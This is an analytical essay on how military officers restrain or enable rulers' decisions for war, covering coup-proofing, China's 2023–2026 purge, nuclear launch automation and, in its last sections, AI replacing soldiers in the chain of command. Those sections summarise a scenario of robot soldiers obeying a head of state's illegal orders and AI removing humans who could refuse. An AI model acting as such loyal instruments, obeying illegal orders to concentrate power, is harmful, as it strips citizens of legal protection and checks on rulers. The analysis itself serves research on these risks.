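Some senior officers had doubts about the operation. On 28 January 1941 Halder noted in his diary that its purpose was unclear, since it would not hurt Britain or improve Germany's economic position. The navy's commander, Erich Raeder, preferred to concentrate on Britain. But the army's leaders went on preparing, and they accepted the war's racial aims as well as its military ones. On 27 March, three days before Hitler's speech about a war of extermination, Brauchitsch told senior commanders that their troops must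 understand the campaign as a struggle of "one race against another".

By the autumn Halder was more optimistic than Hitler. On 1 September Hitler approved an assessment that accepted that the war might last into a second year, a possibility Halder was far from accepting. Hitler would probably have invaded whatever his generals said in 1941, so they did not push him into war as the Russian officers helped to push Nicholas. But they failed to give him a forecast that might have made him hesitate.

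### Are officers more warlike than civilians?

These cases leave out the crises in which officers advised caution and nothing happened. Richard Betts looked at a wider set in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), comparing the advice American officers and civilian officials gave presidents about using force. According to Weeks's recalculation of Betts's cases, the officers were more hawkish than the civilians 21 percent of the time, equally hawkish 65 percent and less hawkish 14 percent.

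The two groups therefore usually agreed. When they disagreed, the officers were the more hawkish side only 60 percent of the time. Betts also found that officers were not especially eager to intervene, but once the president had committed troops, they tended to want more force and fewer restrictions. A ruler who listened to such officers might start no more wars than his civilian advisers recommended, but he might fight larger ones.

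American officers work under civilians who can dismiss them, so their caution may not carry over to dictatorships. Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, tested this across countries and found that states under military government were significantly more likely to start militarised conflicts than states under civilian control. One explanation Sechser considers is that officers have strong incentives to promote the use of force but hold back when civilians can punish them for a botched operation, so they would be less careful when they answer to nobody.

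Sechser's result agrees with Weeks's higher estimate for juntas, and Kim's objection about dangerous borders applies to both. Mukhametov, in *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule*, lists 38 interstate wars between 1946 and 2007. Military regimes started 16 percent of them, fewer than party-based regimes (29 percent) or personalist ones (18 percent). These shares do not account for how many regimes of each type there were, so they don't necessarily contradict Sechser's result. If there were half as many military regimes as party-based ones, the two types would have started wars at about the same rate.

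States may be most warlike when officers and civilians share power. White (2021), in *Generals in the Cabinet*, counted the posts officers held in cabinets and state councils, and compared three theories: that officers in government make a state more aggressive, that they make it more cautious, and that competition between officers and civilians damages its decisions. The evidence best supported the third. This finding fits Japan, where the navy minister hid his service's doubts from the cabinet, and the July crisis, when Moltke and Bethmann Hollweg sent Vienna contradictory advice.

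Kim cites a study by Horowitz and Stam of more than 2,500 national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Leaders who had served in the military but never seen combat were among the most likely to start armed conflicts. Those with combat experience were no more aggressive than other leaders, except where civilian control of the military was weak.

### When officers restrain and when they urge

An officer's advice depends on whether he thinks war is coming anyway. Suppose he values victory at 100, defeat at −100 and peace at 0. He thinks his country has a 45 percent chance of winning now, but only a 30 percent chance in three years because the enemy is rearming. Fighting now is worth −10 on average, and fighting later is worth −40. He should advise peace if he thinks the chance of a later war is below 25 percent. If he thinks it is higher, waiting is worth less than −10, and he should advise attacking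 now, even though he expects to lose.

Moltke repeatedly urged a preventive war before 1914 because he thought Russia would soon be too strong. Nagano reasoned similarly about Japan's shrinking oil reserves. The same kind of calculation supported delay for the German generals who opposed an offensive in the autumn of 1939, because they thought their army would be stronger in a few months.

Much of the calculation about going to war concerns things that officers do not know best. Schub argues in *Informing the Leader* that advisers specialise, some in an enemy's military strength, which is easier to assess, and others in its political attributes, which are harder. An officer describing how fast a neighbour is arming can therefore sound more certain than a diplomat judging whether it intends to attack, even though the decision may depend on that intention. Officers can talk a ruler out of a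 war most effectively when the obstacle is something they can count, such as Italy's shortages in 1939, and when the ruler expects a long war.

How cautious officers are also depends on what their superiors will punish. In Sechser's explanation, officers have a reason to be careful if they would lose their posts after a reckless defeat. Hitler instead threatened officers for their caution in November 1939, when he said he would stamp out the pessimism at army headquarters. Under such a ruler, an officer takes a greater risk by warning of failure than by taking part in it.

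## How rulers free themselves from constraint

When the German generals objected to attacking in the west in November 1939, Hitler threatened them but left most of them in their posts. A ruler can go much further by dismissing the people in his way, taking over their work, killing them, keeping them ignorant or arming someone else against them. Measures that make it harder for the armed forces to overthrow a ruler are called coup-proofing. Many of these measures also make it harder for officers to stop or change his decisions, but they often leave him with an army that fights badly.

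### Sadat replaces his war minister, 1972

Anwar Sadat became president of Egypt in 1970, three years after Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula. His war minister, Mohamed Sadeq, thought Egypt should wait until it could retake all of it, which would have taken years of rearmament. Sadat wanted a smaller war, in which Egyptian troops would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of the far bank. He expected the shock to restart diplomacy. Many senior commanders opposed war when Sadat proposed it in 1972, according to Valens Global's *Sadat's War Strategy*.

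Sadeq seems to have resisted partly by not passing on an order. In his memoirs, Sadat says he ordered the forces to be ready by 15 November 1972, then met his senior commanders on 24 October and found that Sadeq had not told some of them. Sadat had promised that 1971 would be decisive, and it was not, so he had a motive to blame someone else. But the chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly, also recalled Sadeq and other officers arguing with Sadat at that meeting.

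Two days later Sadat announced Sadeq's "resignation". The new war minister, Ahmed Ismail, had lost the post of chief of staff to Sadeq in 1969, as Reuters (1972) noted, so he had little reason to be loyal to Sadeq. Sadat also removed Sadeq's deputy and the navy commander. He then dismissed the head of military intelligence, by one account for failing to warn him of discontent at an air base, and by another because he was suspected of belonging to a group of pro-Sadeq officers considering a move against Sadat.

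Sadat could replace Sadeq easily because Shazly had already worked on a plan for a limited crossing. Sadeq had probably delayed the war, though perhaps not by much, since his successors still needed eleven months to prepare the attack that Egypt launched on 6 October 1973. In 1914, by contrast, Nicholas II had no plan for a partial mobilisation, and a new chief of staff could not have produced one in a day.

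Ismail's obedience led to heavy losses. After the crossing succeeded, Shazly wanted to keep the army near the canal, under the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles. But Syria was losing on its own front, and Sadat ordered an advance deeper into Sinai to relieve it. Shazly and the commanders of both field armies objected, but Ismail told them the decision was political. Egypt attacked on 14 October and lost about 250 tanks in a day. Israeli troops crossed the canal in the other direction the following night.

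### Hitler takes over the command structure, 1938–1941

On 5 November 1937 Hitler told his war minister, his foreign minister and the heads of the three services that Germany would have to take land by force, and that it might attack Austria and Czechoslovakia as early as 1938. According to notes his adjutant wrote up five days later, the war minister, Werner von Blomberg, and the army's commander-in-chief, Werner von Fritsch, warned against making enemies of Britain and France. The foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, also had doubts. By 4 February 1938 all three had lost their posts.

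Hitler does not appear to have planned this. In January Blomberg married a woman who turned out to have a police record for prostitution, and Hitler had been a witness at the wedding. Göring, who wanted Blomberg's job, brought Hitler the police file. Göring and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, also helped revive an accusation that Fritsch was homosexual. A military court cleared Fritsch in March, but Hitler had already replaced him with Brauchitsch.

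Hitler abolished the war ministry rather than appoint another minister, took direct command of the armed forces, and turned the ministry's staff into the armed forces high command under Keitel. This removed the only officer who could speak for all three services in the cabinet. The cabinet met for the last time on 5 February 1938. After that, ministers handled legislation by circulating written drafts, so they no longer had a meeting at which opponents of a policy could discover one another.

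The army still had its own commander-in-chief and general staff, so Brauchitsch and Halder could resist the western offensive in 1939. Hitler had learned from Beck's resignation that he could lose a chief of staff without trouble, but he did not take over the army himself until 19 December 1941, when he used the failure before Moscow to remove Brauchitsch. In September 1942 he also took personal command of Army Group A in the Caucasus and kept it for more than two months. During that time he commanded the army group, the army above it and the armed forces above both.

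An officer could no longer appeal over a superior's head, and no commander stood between Hitler and the army's staff who might soften or delay an order. But Hitler now had to do work that several people had done before. He ran an army group from a headquarters hundreds of kilometres behind it while also directing a world war. The army's staff now handled mainly the eastern front, and Keitel's staff handled the other theatres, so no officer below Hitler could weigh the needs of the eastern front against those of the other theatres. The arrangement protected his authority, but it made the quality of German strategy depend on how much he could read and understand in a day.

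### Terror in the Red Army, 1937–1938

In June 1937 a secret Soviet court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other commanders to death for treason, on evidence obtained by torture. Eight senior officers sat on the court, and only two survived the purge that followed.

The historian Roger Reese used Soviet archives to count the victims of Stalin's purge of the officer corps. The army and air force discharged about 34,000 officers in 1937 and 1938. The secret police arrested roughly 9,500 of them, and the forces had reinstated about 11,600 by May 1940. By Reese's calculation, the army permanently lost 7.7 percent of its officers in 1937 and 3.7 percent in 1938. Older estimates of a quarter or even half of the officer corps were too high because they assumed a much smaller corps. The losses were far heavier at the top, where officers might have been able to restrain Stalin. Three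 of the five marshals died, as did most army and corps commanders.

Terror should in one respect make a coup more likely, because it makes staying loyal dangerous. Suppose that an officer who is safe if he stays loyal would join a plot only if it had at least a 91 percent chance of success. If he instead faces a 40 percent chance of arrest even when he stays loyal, and arrest is as bad for him as a failed plot, he would join at about 55 percent.

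But terror also destroys the trust that a plot requires. If the officer needs two colleagues, and arrests and informers cut his chance of recruiting each one from 70 percent to 20 percent, his chance of recruiting both falls from 49 percent to 4 percent. He is more desperate than before but much less able to act. Stalin's police also arrested officers a few at a time, so those who remained could hope that the charges were true or that the arrests would stop.

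Nobody has found good evidence that Tukhachevsky was plotting, or that the generals were about to stop Stalin from doing something he wanted. In *The Red Army and the Great Terror* (2015), the historian Peter Whitewood argues that Stalin sincerely but wrongly believed foreign agents had infiltrated the army. If so, the generals had hardly constrained him before the purge. The purge still affected what officers were willing to tell him afterwards, because those who had known the dead men knew that innocence had not protected them.

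The Red Army's attack on Finland in November 1939 went badly, and about 127,000 Soviet soldiers died or went missing before Finland accepted terms in March 1940. The purge was only partly to blame. It removed experienced commanders when the army badly needed them, but Reese points out that the army was growing so quickly that it would have been desperately short of trained officers anyway. Even without the purge, lieutenants who had never led a platoon would have been leading companies.

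### Saddam Hussein and Kuwait, 1990

A ruler who keeps a decision secret can avoid opposition without punishing anyone. In July 1990 Saddam Hussein ordered the Republican Guard, originally his bodyguard, to prepare to invade Kuwait. The Guard answered to him through its own chain of command, so he could bypass the regular army's leaders. Nizar al-Khazraji, the army's chief of staff, and Abdul Jabbar Shanshal, the defence minister, learned of the invasion only after it had begun on 2 August.

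Khazraji told this story after he went into exile, when he had good reason to distance himself from the war. But it fits other Iraqi officers' accounts and the evidence that few people took part in the planning. Khazraji also said he later warned Saddam in writing that Iraq would lose a war with the United States. Saddam replaced him that autumn.

Because Saddam kept the army's leaders out of the decision to invade Kuwait, they could not question the plan, ask for a postponement or look for allies. Excluding commanders is easier when an operation needs fewer people. The Republican Guard could overrun Kuwait in about two days with little help. Had Saddam needed the whole army, he would have had to tell its commanders much earlier, as Hitler had to tell his in 1939.

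Secrecy also deprived Saddam of any advice the regular staff could have given him about holding Kuwait against an American army. That advice probably would not have mattered. The few men who knew about the invasion beforehand seem not to have opposed it, and Saddam kept his army in Kuwait even after hundreds of thousands of coalition troops had gathered in Saudi Arabia. Putin's secrecy in February 2022 probably did him more harm, because his plan depended on units that had almost no time to prepare.

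### Rival armies

Counterbalancing is the form of coup-proofing that sets rival armed forces against one another. Examples include the Republican Guard, party militias, heavily armed police and special brigades commanded by a ruler's relatives.

The rival force can help stop a coup even if it could not defeat the army. The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied new data on states' security forces along with 16 cases, and found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. According to Hamilton College's summary of her argument, it works mainly by giving some soldiers an incentive to resist. Coups usually succeed when everyone quickly concludes that they have succeeded. If a brigade with its own commander and privileges keeps fighting for a day, officers who would have joined the winning side can no longer tell which side is winning.

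Creating such a force is risky because the army can see its purpose and may strike before the force is ready. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, argues that dictators therefore tend to create one after a failed coup. The study compares the change in counterbalancing in countries that had a failed coup with the change over the same period in countries that did not. This difference-in-differences design removes worldwide trends, such as a general growth in paramilitary forces, as long as the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Kyzym found a statistically significant but moderate effect.

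Libya under Muammar Gaddafi fits the argument closely. Gaddafi took power in 1969 at the head of a council of twelve officers and shared it with them to some extent for six years. In 1975 some of them organised a coup, which failed and gave him both a reason and an opportunity to stop sharing power. He cut the council to five members and abolished it in 1977, and began to fill sensitive posts with members of his own tribe. After crushing another revolt in 1980, he armed "revolutionary committees" and set up several overlapping paramilitary units.

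A failed coup reveals who is disloyal and leaves the survivors weak and anxious to prove their loyalty. Jun Sudduth, in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues more broadly that dictators are more likely to eliminate rivals when those rivals are temporarily unable to mount a coup, for instance just after the dictator has seized power in one himself. A purge may therefore be a sign that the ruler feels safe. Insiders can restrain a ruler by threatening to remove him, but if they try and fail, they will probably lose that power.

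### What coup-proofing costs on the battlefield

Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, argues that counterbalancing weakens an army because it takes resources from the regular forces and makes coordination harder.

Holding troops back to watch the rest of the army can seriously weaken a ruler's force at the front. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester argued in 1916 that when two sides can aim at each other from a distance, a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. Suppose a ruler has 100 equally good battalions and keeps 30 of them in the capital as guards. The 70 he sends to the front have only 49 percent of the full army's strength by Lanchester's rule, because 0.7² is 0.49. Real battles seldom follow the rule closely, and a ruler can send his guards to the front if he accepts the risk. The calculation also leaves out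 the coordination problem, which may be worse.

*The Dictator's Army* (2015), by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, examines four coup-proofing practices inside army units. A ruler who fears a coup promotes officers for loyalty over ability. He restricts training, because large exercises put armed men on the move under commanders who are learning to work together. He centralises command, so that officers must ask permission to move. He also discourages units from talking to one another and has informers report on their officers. He does these things because an officer who can coordinate infantry, tanks and artillery without asking anyone could also coordinate a coup.

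Talmadge distinguishes basic tactical skill, such as using cover and weapons properly, from complex operations, which require different kinds of units to act together and adapt quickly. Coup-proofing damages complex operations most. A coup-proofed army may be able to hold a trench but not to counterattack when the enemy breaks through next to it.

She compares North and South Vietnam, Iran and Iraq, and units within the same army. South Vietnam generally fought worse than the North even though it had American weapons and advisers. But its 1st Division, under a capable commander who trained it seriously, fought much better than most of its other units. Differences within one army are useful evidence because national wealth, culture and equipment cannot easily explain them.

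Coup-proofing can severely weaken an army, as it did in Gaddafi's Libya. In 1987 Chadian troops in pickup trucks, with French support, overran Libyan bases defended by tanks and aircraft. The Libyans were also fighting far from home in a desert their enemies knew well, so coup-proofing was not the only cause of their defeat.

A ruler who frees himself from his generals in this way may face another constraint before he acts, because his army may be unable to do what he wants. Leaders who coup-proof heavily seem to start fewer disputes with other states. This seems to conflict with Weeks's finding that personalist rulers start more, because her measure of personalism includes a form of coup-proofing, the creation of loyal new forces. The two results use different measures, and both could be true. A weak army may make a sensible ruler cautious, but a ruler who has silenced his officers may not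 find out that his army is weak.

### Stalin and Saddam give their commanders more room

Early in the war with Germany, Stalin overruled his officers. In late July 1941 Zhukov, then chief of the General Staff, urged him to give up Kiev before the Germans surrounded it. Stalin removed Zhukov from the post. In September the Germans surrounded the Soviet forces there and captured hundreds of thousands of men. In May 1942 a Soviet offensive near Kharkov ended in another encirclement after Stalin refused to halt it in time.

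During 1942 Stalin relied more on Zhukov and on Alexander Vasilevsky, who became chief of the General Staff that June. He let them spend weeks preparing the counteroffensive that surrounded the German army at Stalingrad in November. On 9 October he ended the requirement that political commissars approve commanders' orders.

In the spring of 1943, Stalin's officers probably changed one of his decisions. The Germans were preparing to attack a bulge in the front around Kursk, and Stalin was inclined to strike first. In a report dated 8 April, Zhukov advised him to let the Germans attack and wear themselves out against prepared defences. Vasilevsky agreed, and Stalin accepted the plan on 12 April. According to Zhukov's and Vasilevsky's memoirs, Stalin wavered again in May, and they talked him out of attacking early. Zhukov's report is strong evidence that he gave the advice, but the evidence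 that Stalin wanted to attack first comes mostly from the two marshals, who took credit for dissuading him.

Saddam made a similar change during his war with Iran. He had invaded in 1980 with an army full of political appointees, and he controlled it so tightly that units often sat waiting for orders. In February 1986 Iranian troops captured the Faw peninsula at the southern tip of Iraq. Iraqi counterattacks failed, and that summer Iraq also lost the Iranian town of Mehran, which it had seized in May. Talmadge describes how Saddam then gave commanders more freedom, promoted more of them on merit and allowed intensive training, especially in an expanded Republican Guard. In April 1988, after months of rehearsal, the army retook Faw in less than two days. It won several more battles before Iran accepted a ceasefire.

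Iraq had other advantages by 1988. Iran was exhausted and short of weapons, while Iraq had far more tanks, used chemical weapons on a large scale, and received intelligence from the United States. Some of these advantages had existed for years without producing such victories, which suggests that the change in command mattered too.

Stalin and Saddam both loosened control over their officers when the foreign enemy became more dangerous than the officers were, then took much of it back after the war. In 1946 Stalin sent Zhukov to command a minor military district and had the head of the air force arrested. Saddam sidelined some of his most successful generals after the ceasefire.

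Stalin and Saddam Hussein had given up some control over how to fight, but not over whether to fight. Zhukov could tell Stalin when to attack at Kursk, but telling him to make peace would have been far more dangerous. The Iraqi reforms created the force that invaded Kuwait in 1990, but they gave officers no say in whether Iraq went to war, and the army's chief of staff did not know about the invasion in advance. A ruler who lets his generals plan well can become more dangerous to his neighbours, because he gets a better army and still decides alone when to use it.

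### China's purge, 2023–2026

China's Central Military Commission had seven members when the Communist Party chose it in October 2022. By the autumn of 2026 only two were left.

| Member in 2022 | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still chairman |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled from the party in September 2026 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expelled in October 2025 |
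| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from March 2023 | Lost his posts in October 2023, expelled in June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled in September 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspended in November 2024, expelled in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice-chairman since October 2025, Politburo member since October 2026 |

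The purge began in 2023 with the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear and conventional missiles, and with officers in charge of buying weapons. It then spread to the other services and the regional commands. A court has since sentenced two former defence ministers, Li Shangfu and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe, to death with a reprieve, which Chinese courts usually commute to life in prison.

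Zhang Youxia's fall was the most surprising. His father had been a close friend of Xi's father, and he had long seemed Xi's closest ally in the army. The authorities announced investigations of him and Liu in January 2026 and removed both from the state's version of the commission in late August, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*. The Politburo expelled them from the party on 21 September. The official charges, reported in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), are that the two men formed cliques, were disloyal to the party, and took very large bribes for helping others win promotion. Their cases have gone to military prosecutors.

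The party's Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October and confirmed the expulsion of 33 civilian and military leaders, according to ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026). Sixteen came from the armed forces, UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo* reported. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* counts 34 people punished, which may include the former financial regulator Li Yunze, who lost his party posts. Only 279 of the 376 full and alternate members elected in 2022, or 74 percent, attended. In NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026), the analyst Neil Thomas called this the lowest rate since Mao's time. Some members may have been absent for other reasons, so the number of absences doesn't show how many were purged.

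The meeting raised Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the first such promotion outside a party congress since 1994, but it did not fill the commission's five empty seats, which were still vacant in early December.

Xi has filled many posts below that level. Xinhua's *Xi presents orders to promote two military officers to rank of general* (2026) reports that he promoted two officers to full general in early July. According to UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China's plenum*, the South China Morning Post used the insignia officers wore at the October meeting to identify probable new leaders of the regional commands, including Vice Admiral Wang Xiangfeng in the south and Lieutenant General Peng Jingtang in the north. The government has not announced these appointments, and some may be temporary. General Yang Zhibin, whose appointment became known in 2025, leads the Eastern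 Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan.

In early December the commission issued new rules for assessing, promoting and rotating officers. The army's newspaper admitted that judging political loyalty remains "difficult", especially in officers who hide their real motives, according to RTP's *China revê critérios de promoção militar para reforçar lealdade política*. The newspaper called for watching how officers behave on and off duty, in public and in private. Dictators have long had this problem, and a purge makes it worse by giving disloyal officers even more reason to sound loyal.

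Outsiders cannot tell how much of the purge is about corruption. Chinese officers have bought promotions, and removing people who paid for their posts could eventually improve the army. Xi may also have wanted to break up networks of officers who owed their careers to Zhang Youxia or Miao Hua. The two aims overlap, since a general who sells promotions also gains followers. If Sudduth is right, Xi could purge such powerful men because they were in no position to resist. The charge of forming cliques suggests that he thought they might be able to resist later.

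Some unconfirmed reports attribute Zhang Youxia's fall to a disagreement with Xi over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. The published charges don't mention such a dispute, and no document has appeared showing that Zhang opposed an attack. The case fails the first two tests for a constraint because nobody outside the leadership knows whether Xi wanted to do something that Zhang was preventing.

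### Two readings for Taiwan

One reading is that the purge makes an attack less likely for now. An invasion of Taiwan would require the navy, air force, missile units and army to work together across more than 130 kilometres of sea, under commanders who trusted one another. Many commanders are new to their posts. Zhang Youxia, who fought against Vietnam in 1979, was the most senior officer with combat experience. The analyst Ruby Osman finds it hard to imagine that such upheaval would not cause problems for a full-scale operation against Taiwan (The Straits Times, *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability*, 2026). Soha's *Một vị tướng Trung Quốc bất ngờ thăng tiến chưa từng thấy* (2026) reports that three Taiwanese officials also think the purge could hamper Chinese preparations.

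China has continued its routine military operations, including weapons tests and increasingly complex exercises. In November, a senior Taiwanese security official said that dozens of Chinese warships had recently carried out unannounced drills. A blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island would require much less coordination than an invasion.

The other reading is that fewer people can now object. The one officer left on the commission with Xi has spent most of his career in political work and discipline inspection. He has little experience of commanding operations, so he may not be well placed to judge whether a landing would succeed. His colleagues' fate also gives him reason to be careful about what he says. Officers lower down may know the army's weaknesses well, but they have reason to be careful too, because they have seen what happened to the people who promoted them.

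Both readings can be right at once, and together they are more worrying than either alone. Suppose Xi would attack if he thought the chance of success was at least 60 percent. Before the purge the true chance is 50 percent, his generals tell him so, and he does not attack. The purge lowers the true chance to 40 percent, but frightened new commanders report 70 percent, and he attacks. The purge has then made war more likely even though it left the army less ready. But if Xi knows how much damage he has done and discounts the reports, he will wait.

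Some evidence suggests that Xi does not assume his officials obey him or inform him well. ABC Color reports that in a January speech, which a party journal published in October, he complained that some directives are ignored or applied wrongly. He was talking about the whole party, though, and a ruler who notices disobedience may respond by demanding more obedience instead of more candour.

Xi wants the armed forces to be more combat-ready by August 2027, their hundredth anniversary. James Char, a scholar of the Chinese military in Singapore, does not expect him to fill the vacancies on the Central Military Commission before the party congress late that year. Zhang Shengmin may play a large part in vetting the candidates, and could have to answer for anyone who later turns out to be corrupt. That would give him a strong reason to recommend officers with clean records and no enemies over those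 who have argued with their superiors.

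## What automated execution would remove from the chain of command

A ruler who purges his officers replaces them with others, who may also refuse orders. If machines did the officers' work, fewer people could refuse. Nuclear forces are the oldest case, because since the Cold War their planners have had to prepare for an attack that kills the ruler or leaves him minutes to respond.

### Nuclear launch in Russia and North Korea

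A Russian president cannot fire a missile by himself. The Cheget, the briefcase that accompanies him, sends his permission to the General Staff, which transmits the launch order and the unlocking codes to the missile crews. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also have briefcases, and published accounts disagree about whether the president needs their consent.

Russia inherited this system from the Soviet Union, whose last leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, lost control of it for about three days in August 1991. Plotters who tried to overthrow him, including the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, cut him off at his holiday house in Crimea. By some later accounts, the commanders of the rocket forces, the air force and the navy agreed to ignore any launch order from the plotters. None came, so nobody knows whether they would have kept to the agreement. In a real attack they would also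 have had little time to confer, because a government that wants to launch before enemy missiles land may have only minutes, as the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out.

Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill everyone who could order retaliation, so they built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), once someone had switched the system on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its link to the leadership, and if the link was dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

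Perimeter bypassed the General Staff but kept a human crew. Officers usually obey partly because a superior can punish them, but this crew would have received authority to fire only when its superiors were probably dead. Firing also would not have saved anyone at home. The crew might therefore have refused, which gives a ruler who wants retaliation to be certain a reason to replace it with a machine.

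The best-known case used to argue for keeping people in such systems is that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, when an early-warning system reported an American attack. He correctly judged the warning a false alarm and did not pass it on as real. But he was not refusing an order or restraining a ruler who wanted war, so his case is good evidence that a person can catch a machine's mistake and much weaker evidence that a launch crew would disobey.

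North Korea adopted a law in September 2022 that gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear forces. If an attack endangers the command system, the law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike under a plan drawn up in advance. There is no public evidence that North Korea has built a machine to launch the strike, and "automatic" may mean only that officers have standing orders. In that case, Kim still depends on officers to obey him after his death.

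In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether taking people out of the process makes a nuclear threat more convincing. They surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention, while others read that humans would control the launch. The automated version made members of the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat and members of parliament 9 points more likely to support backing down.

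The effects are modest, and it is unclear why the automated threat swayed the members of parliament, since they did not find it more believable. Respondents were also told that the machine existed, whereas a real government would have to consider whether Russia was bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim to have such a machine may be more credible from an autocracy known not to trust its army.

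A dictator could therefore gain an advantage abroad by removing officers from nuclear launch. But a machine that he cannot override also takes the decision away from him, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that leaders dislike giving up control over crucial decisions. Most dictators would probably rather keep the decision to launch and automate the steps that follow.

### AI in the chain of command in 2026

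Armies already use AI between the decision and the use of force, mostly to find targets, sort intelligence and draft plans. Much of this work uses decision-support systems, which analyse information or propose options while a human still formally makes the decision. These systems serve decision-makers across the chain of command, according to *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the American think tank IAPS. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* reports that language models are now part of military work in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed that battlefield data was being used to train targeting models inside Delta, the country's command-and-control system.

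The United States is moving in the same direction. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools, reached 1.5 million users in six months, according to War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for joint command relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and also aims to connect nuclear command with the same network. Washington and Beijing have informally agreed not to automate nuclear decisions.

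Humans formally decide on the use of force in most of these systems. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions, according to The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*, but it does not require a person to approve every target. Some weapons already in service can select and attack targets on their own once someone has activated them.

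A person who only approves a machine's proposals may not restrain it much. An officer who has to approve 1,000 targets in a twelve-hour shift has 43 seconds for each. Military Times' *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) compares such officers to the operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. The machine halted so often, with error messages that explained so little, that operators got used to pressing a key to continue. It gave six patients overdoses, three of them fatal.

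This warning is about mistakes, and requiring a human to decide is a sensible precaution against them. The requirement does little to constrain a dictator, because he can meet it by making the decision himself. Ogarkov and Xu Qinxian could object because they had a part in carrying out decisions that others had made.

Automation is removing people from the bottom of the chain first. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, cites the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, in which one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones. The drones replace pilots who could have questioned an order. The next step is a lead drone that receives an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and divides the work among a swarm. A human then commands only the lead drone instead of directing each one. Torges sees no reason in principle why armies could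 not repeat this step at each higher level until only the person at the top remains.

### Replacing the people a ruler needs

Hume thought that a ruler needed his soldiers' good opinion because he could not frighten a whole country by himself. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could free rulers from that need. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that were better than human experts and could control robots could do all of their work. Developers could also build these systems to be loyal to one person from the start, whereas a ruler has to earn and keep a soldier's loyalty.

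They do not expect this to happen by default, since many people will press for military AI to obey the law. But a ruler has reasons to want loyal machines, and competition with a foreign rival could rush their deployment. In one of their scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers as tensions rise. The manufacturer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, and the robots obey some illegal orders.

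The paper is mainly about people seizing power, including in democracies, but a dictator who already has power could use the same machines. Before a war, he would need fewer people to pass on and carry out his orders. If each person independently complies with probability 0.95, an order that depends on two people is carried out with a probability of about 0.90, compared with 0.60 for one that depends on ten. He could also choose two people much more carefully than ten. Quiet resistance would become harder as well. A commander can exaggerate a shortage of ammunition or choose the mildest reading of an order, but a machine without aims of its own has no reason to do either.

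Insiders who want to remove a dictator after a failed war need someone with weapons to do it. Military police arrested Mussolini in 1943, and in 1964 Khrushchev's guards answered to one of the plotters. If the guards were machines under the ruler's control, every minister could turn against him after a defeat and still have no way to remove him.

A ruler could gain this protection by automating only part of his army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and a similarly small automated force might be enough to protect a ruler. The threat of removal could therefore disappear long before the army could fight a foreign war without people. But, as with any force built to rival the regular army, officers might attempt a coup before the automated force was ready.

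### How much can armies automate?

The replacement argument assumes that machines can do the work, which Jon Lindsay doubts in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). He argues that current AI makes prediction less expensive, but that prediction is useful only with good data and clear judgments about what to aim for. Companies can often supply both because they operate under stable rules and repeat the same tasks millions of times. Wars, however, are rare, enemies deliberately do the unexpected, and governments disagree about their aims. Lindsay therefore expects AI to do best in the most bureaucratic parts of an army, such as logistics, administration and personnel. He also expects it to make armies more dependent on people, who have to supply data, repair systems and decide what the machines should do.

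David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, argued that military software becomes reliable only after people fix it in use. He gave the example of programmers who travelled to navy ships by helicopter to make such fixes. A missile defence system would have had to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

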